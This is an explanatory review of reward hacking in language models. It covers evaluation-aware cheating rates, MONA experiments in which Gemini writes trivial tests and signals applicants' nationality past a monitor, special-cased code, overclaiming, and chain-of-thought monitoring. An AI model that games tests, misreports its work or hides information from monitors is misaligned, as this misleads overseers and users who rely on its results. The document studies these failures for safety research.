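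Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence mentioning a test and in 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model that cheats less when the prompt mentions a test.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. It covers only one sentence and one environment because such tests are expensive. The environment was an obvious trap and unlike the tasks that models usually get. After another researcher commented, peralice dropped the original title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid".

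There is also an innocent explanation. The sentence does not forbid cheating, but it implies that conduct matters more than the score, so a cooperative model that had thought the loophole was allowed might stop using it. Similarly, GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tests once it had clear instructions to stop and report them. This would still not explain why the sentence didn't have the same effect on Fable 5.1.

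On the other hand, 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it suspects nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model works out by itself that it is in a test in 40% of the runs without the sentence, and cheats in only 7% of those. Its rate in the remaining runs would then have to be

$$\frac{34 - 0.4 \times 7}{0.6} = 52\%,$$

which is close to Fable 5.1's 57%. On these numbers, most of the apparent improvement from one model to the next would come from recognizing the trap. If Fable 5.2 never recognizes the trap without help, the whole drop from 57% to 34% is a real improvement.

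Nobody outside Anthropic can say which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic's published figures don't settle it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

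### Two readings of a low rate

Some models now hardly ever cheat in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than 1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. On a hopeful reading, developers have learned to train cheating away, and Cotra's claim is wrong or at least premature. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra sentence, and OpenAI's monitor flagged deception about half as often in GPT-5 as in o3 during real use, where there was no test to recognize.

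A more troubling interpretation is that models have learned to recognize tests for cheating. If so, peralice's other results are more worrying than the headline figure. On a larger set of traps that peralice is developing, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments and cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first took the flagged runs for grader errors. But peralice then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and that the differences were large enough to change what its solutions did.

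For comparison, peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from a published programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, and the model cheated. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This closely matches Cotra's prediction, since the cheating that went away was the kind that is easiest to detect with tests.

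Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models security tasks with increasingly strict warnings. The strictest warning, that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, and four models cheated more under the strictest warning. This is only indirect evidence about Cotra's claim, because a warning in a prompt doesn't change the model as a penalty in training does.

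There is direct evidence for the darker reading in the case of Fable 5.2, but much less in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, treats a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and sides with the user. They chose the transcript as an illustration. It doesn't show how often OpenAI's models do this, or that Astra's low rate depends on it.

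Cotra's claim is probably too strong as she stated it. Less cheating in real use benefits users, even if some models have also learned to avoid the forms of cheating that people look for. A fair test would start with two copies of one model, penalize cheating in only one of them, and compare both on tasks that neither could distinguish from ordinary use. If the penalized copy cheated just as often, Cotra would be right. None of these studies ran such a test. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training, not only after release.

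## Would process-based training have prevented it?

People use "process-based training" for two proposals. In step scoring, a person or a reward model marks each step of a model's written reasoning, as in the DeepMind and OpenAI studies. Training usually adds the marks together, so a step can also earn credit for later steps. In advance approval, which Karnofsky described and Byrnes doubted, a supervisor judges each action before seeing its results, and those results never affect training.

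Both methods might have caught some special-casing and overclaiming, but neither would have reliably prevented them. By 2025 researchers had evidence on each, and it was more favorable to advance approval.

### MONA: rewarding one action at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned advance approval into an algorithm called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. Training optimizes only the current action, while the supervisor who approves that action considers its future consequences.

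Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $i$ with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, up to the last step $T$:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

(Developers often give later rewards slightly less weight.) MONA credits the action only with

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is any reward that arrives immediately and $r_i^{A}$ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The supervisor can be a person, another model, a hand-written rule or even a whole research project. Whoever it is must not look at what the action actually led to.

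A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, because the supervisor can approve a step as part of a larger plan. But the plan has to make sense to the supervisor beforehand.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. For example, one step might weaken a check and a later step might exploit the weakness. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because it led to the later reward. MONA doesn't credit the first step with that reward, so the model has no incentive to learn it, even if the supervisor would never have noticed the trick.

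### Ten tests with the same answer

The main experiment is similar to test special-casing. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The first copy then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

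For the leap-year problem, a model could write ten tests that all use odd-numbered years. Every test would be correct, since none of those years is a leap year, and this program would pass them all:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return False
```

Suppose that the model's programs would pass only 70% of a more varied set of tests, and that the grader gives both sets full marks. In the experiment, the score for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. The step of writing the tests would then earn this much credit:

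| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Varied years | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Odd years only | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer either set.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, often all with the same answer. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both versions had the same graders and tried easy tests during training, but only the ordinary version came to write them regularly. These results held across ten repetitions of each method.

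Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers had to make the task artificial. They told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve. They acknowledged that this subtly affected what the model learned. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a leading coding model.

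### A Welsh teacher and a blocked camera

In another experiment, Gemini reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

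With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrites. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the rewrite praised her very low ratio of debt to income. When it described her as English, with everything else unchanged, the rewrite warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

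This result is also evidence against step scoring. The monitor scored the rewrite, an intermediate step, and the model satisfied it while covertly passing the information on, because the rewrite was also rewarded for the final decision. Farquhar and colleagues write that step-level rewards under ordinary training favour a process that looks good and also gets a high final score. That can make a bad process harder to detect.

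The last experiment used an agent in a small grid instead of a language model. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data that DeepMind released, that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA and an ideal supervisor cheated in no episodes and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

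An ideal supervisor is hard to obtain. Heath replaced it with a classifier that had learned to tell good behaviour from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and DeepMind's had lasted about a million. But an agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that the method prevents it.

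In DeepMind's loan experiment, the method failed when the researchers based their approval of each rewrite on how well a fixed copy of the model decided the application afterwards. The model quickly went back to signalling nationality through its tone. Approval has to depend on whether the action seems good, because basing it on results brings back the incentive to game the reward.

### Special-casing takes only one step

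MONA does not stop a model from gaming its reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues describe this weakness in their programming experiment, where the model can special-case the tests when writing the program by checking for each expected input and hard-coding the answer. If the tests include the year 2000, `return year == 2000` earns its reward as soon as the tests run, and MONA counts immediate rewards.

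Karnofsky's stricter version doesn't reward test results at all, so a supervisor could reject the leap-year function before it received any reward. Longer programs need more careful reading, but the *EvilGenie* experiments suggest that a language model may be able to do much of that reading. The stricter version would probably prevent most blatant special-casing, though a developer could get much of the same benefit with less effort by keeping the tests and also penalizing programs that a reviewer rejects.

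Overclaiming is even harder to prevent with process-based training. The reader judges a report as soon as it arrives, so a false report can earn reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix a similar problem, a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Under any kind of training, the remedy for overclaiming is a supervisor who can compare the report with a record of the work.

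MONA should help most with tampering. If an agent edits a test file and runs the tests several steps later, the edit gets no credit when the tests pass, and a supervisor is unlikely to approve of it. But in METR's graphics-chip task, o3 put its tricks in the program it submitted for scoring. If writing and submitting that program count as one step, the agent is rewarded for the tampering immediately.

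A lot therefore depends on what developers count as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than a supervisor can evaluate accurately. They argue that gaming within one step is usually easier to notice than gaming spread over many. Events since 2025 partly support them. People did notice models hard-coding answers, but it is harder to notice this in every one of millions of training attempts.

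### Why DeepSeek stopped scoring steps

Step scoring had a more practical test at DeepSeek, which tried process-supervised reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the attempt among its failures, for three reasons:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
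3. A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it costs computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

The risk of reward gaming had led people to recommend process-based training, and it was also one of DeepSeek's reasons for rejecting one form of it. The researchers who gave the warnings might fairly reply that this risk applies to any learned grader, and DeepSeek did avoid outcome-supervised reward models for reasoning tasks too.

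DeepSeek found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search. OpenAI had tested the first of these uses in 2023, when it reported a "negative alignment tax". But DeepSeek judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation. It published no figures for this comparison and wrote that its failures did not show the approach could never work.

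According to research reviewed in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), part of the problem is how training combines the scores for individual steps. Suppose a reward model gives three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.0. If the language model adds five harmless steps that each score 0.9, the total rises to 6.5, even though the bad step remains. If training counts only the lowest score, the result stays at 0.2 however many harmless steps the model adds. The survey reports that this change substantially reduces the gaming, but it doesn't help if the reward model gives the bad step a high score.

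### Scoring what agents do

Interest in step-level rewards revived as developers trained agents that use tools over long tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends rewarding individual tool calls, because a reward for the final state doesn't constrain the steps before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argues nearly the opposite, that rare rewards are harder to game because they give a model fewer things to exploit. Both arguments are reasonable, since rewarding each step blocks some bad routes to the final score but also gives the model more scores to game.

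*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example of a process-based reward that can be gamed. Its training rewards agents for following a good workflow, such as fixing a program and retrying until it works, and a language model judges some of these requirements. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly describes agents that call a tool because the procedure requires it, then don't use the result.

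The researchers responded by adding checks written as exact rules, for example against repeating a command or running one that does nothing. A step that breaks a rule scores −1, and any other step scores 0. The rules never give a positive score, so an agent can't collect reward by taking steps that satisfy them. The researchers say this largely prevents the most common tricks, but somebody has to think of each trick first, which is also a limitation of test suites.

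These fake retries look a lot like overclaiming. The agent fakes diligence for a judge who can't tell it from real diligence, much as Byrnes expected of models that work for auditors.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Some people at OpenAI had already preferred to leave a model's reasoning unscored so that it stayed honest, and reasoning models have strengthened their case. An unscored chain of thought can contain things the model would never put in an answer. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example of what models write before exploiting a flaw in their reward. They cite a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that monitors can catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning, and that training on the reasoning may make it less faithful.

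An invented example shows how penalizing bad thoughts can go wrong. On a hard programming task, honest attempts pass the tests 10% of the time and special-cased ones always pass. Passing earns 1. A monitor subtracts a penalty if the chain of thought mentions a plan to special-case. The average rewards are:

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
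| Special-cases and says so in its reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Special-cases and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A larger penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but silent cheating remains the most rewarding at any penalty. A model might still become honest if it rarely tries cheating silently or can't work out the trick without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues see some hope in the second possibility, arguing that current models need the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard problems, but returning true only for the year 2000 is too simple to be one of them.

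Many researchers now advise developers not to train on the chain of thought if they can avoid it. In January 2026 an industry body published the same advice in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which recommends that, all else equal, developers "prefer not to train CoTs to “look nice.”" (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

This conflicts directly with the advice of 2022 and 2023 to reward reasoning that people endorse. According to the later advice, unrewarded reasoning is valuable evidence, and rewarding endorsed reasoning would spoil it. Both could be right about different models. In 2023, the written steps were mostly part of the answer that readers saw. Reasoning models now write long private reasoning that developers can monitor, so developers have more to lose by shaping it.

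Neither Korbak and colleagues nor the Frontier Model Forum rules out step scoring. Korbak and colleagues think it might improve a model's behaviour by changing how the model reasons, and that a large improvement could justify a small loss of monitoring. They call this plausible but far from clear.

The conflict affects advance approval less, because a supervisor can approve or reject a proposed command without scoring the private reasoning that led to it. Training on these decisions may still change the reasoning somewhat, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the command.

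Leaving the reasoning unscored does not guarantee that it will be honest either. In one run of the loan experiment, DeepMind accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in its tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it never discovered that doing so would be rewarded.

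### What happened when companies scored it by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained on chains of thought, which gives some idea of how much harm it does. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that several models had received rewards that depended partly on their reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of such training would do damage, and has kept its policy against it.

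Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, broadly agreed. It estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing the models.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least the second such accident at the company. The post argues that the mistake significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave.

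These cases suggest that scoring the reasoning a little is not disastrous. They are weaker evidence about the effects of deliberately scoring each step, which would apply far more pressure throughout training.

### Can it compete?

Whether developers pay a price for outcome-based training in the amount of data they need is partly a mathematical question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how to turn one kind of data into the other. Given many records of attempts with only a total score for each, a developer can look for a reward for every step such that the rewards in each record add up to its total. The developer then trains as if someone had scored the steps. The error in judging how good a model is, compared with using the true step rewards, is at most proportional to

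$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of records, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ is large if the records rarely contain the situations and actions that matter.

The proof shows that $C$ can depend on how often the data contains single steps, rather than whole sequences of actions. Many people had expected it to depend on whole sequences, which would have made it too large to be useful for long tasks. The remaining disadvantage grows only as a power of the number of steps, but it can still be large. If nothing else in the formula changes, tasks with ten times as many steps need 1,000 times as many records for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and real training may need far fewer.

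*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) qualifies the result for models that gather their own data by trying things out. It identifies problems that are easy to learn with a reward at every step but fundamentally harder with a reward only at the end. Outcome-based training is therefore sometimes less efficient than training with step scores, but developers have no general mathematical reason to collect those scores.

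The theorem does not cover gaming, because it assumes that the total score is the true sum of each step's value. Three weak leap-year tests violate that assumption, and more data would not fix the tests.

Step scoring has looked competitive with outcome scoring in small or narrow settings, but not at scale. It picked better answers in OpenAI's mathematics experiment, and DeepMind's 2022 comparison gave it at most a slight edge in training. DeepSeek then got very strong results without it. Nobody has published a full-scale comparison in which a leading developer put equal effort into both, so step scoring may be more promising than DeepSeek's experience suggests.

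The theory behind advance approval is more encouraging than Byrnes's objections suggest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour if the supervisor can perfectly estimate the value of each action, and that with an imperfect expert as supervisor it does at least as well as imitating the expert. Both proofs assume perfect training and an accurate measure of what the expert could achieve from each situation, and real supervisors know much less than that. The researchers accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training and, like Byrnes, they doubt that it could produce AlphaGo's move 37.

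In the test-writing experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, because the reward was a faulty measure of program quality. A developer who compared the two models by their training scores would have picked the one that wrote worse programs. Where tests are good, as in much of mathematics and competitive programming, a lower reward would mean the model was actually worse.

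### Did developers switch?

Ought had expected problems with early advanced systems to push people towards supervising process in high-stakes uses, if that was realistic by then. Models have caused many problems since 2025, but no leading developer has announced a switch to process supervision. Companies publish little about how they train, and some may well reward intermediate steps for certain tasks. But by 2026 OpenAI, which had promoted scoring models' intermediate steps in 2023, was treating rewards on the chain of thought as accidents to investigate and prevent.

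Developers mostly repaired outcome-based training. Anthropic reduced special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of repair "patching" and recommended it too. In January 2025 they wrote that MONA, their version of process-based training, was probably unnecessary for current systems and that developers should first try to monitor and detect gaming.

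Their reason was that patching works while people can still recognize bad behaviour, correct the reward and replace the model before it does serious harm. They expected this to fail for systems much more capable than people. Ought's prediction could still prove right for the same reason, since its proviso about a realistic option leaves room for a later switch. But it was wrong about how companies would respond to the gaming that actually appeared. Ought had assumed that the trouble would make it clear that process-based training was better, but when models hard-coded answers, it mostly showed that the tests were bad.
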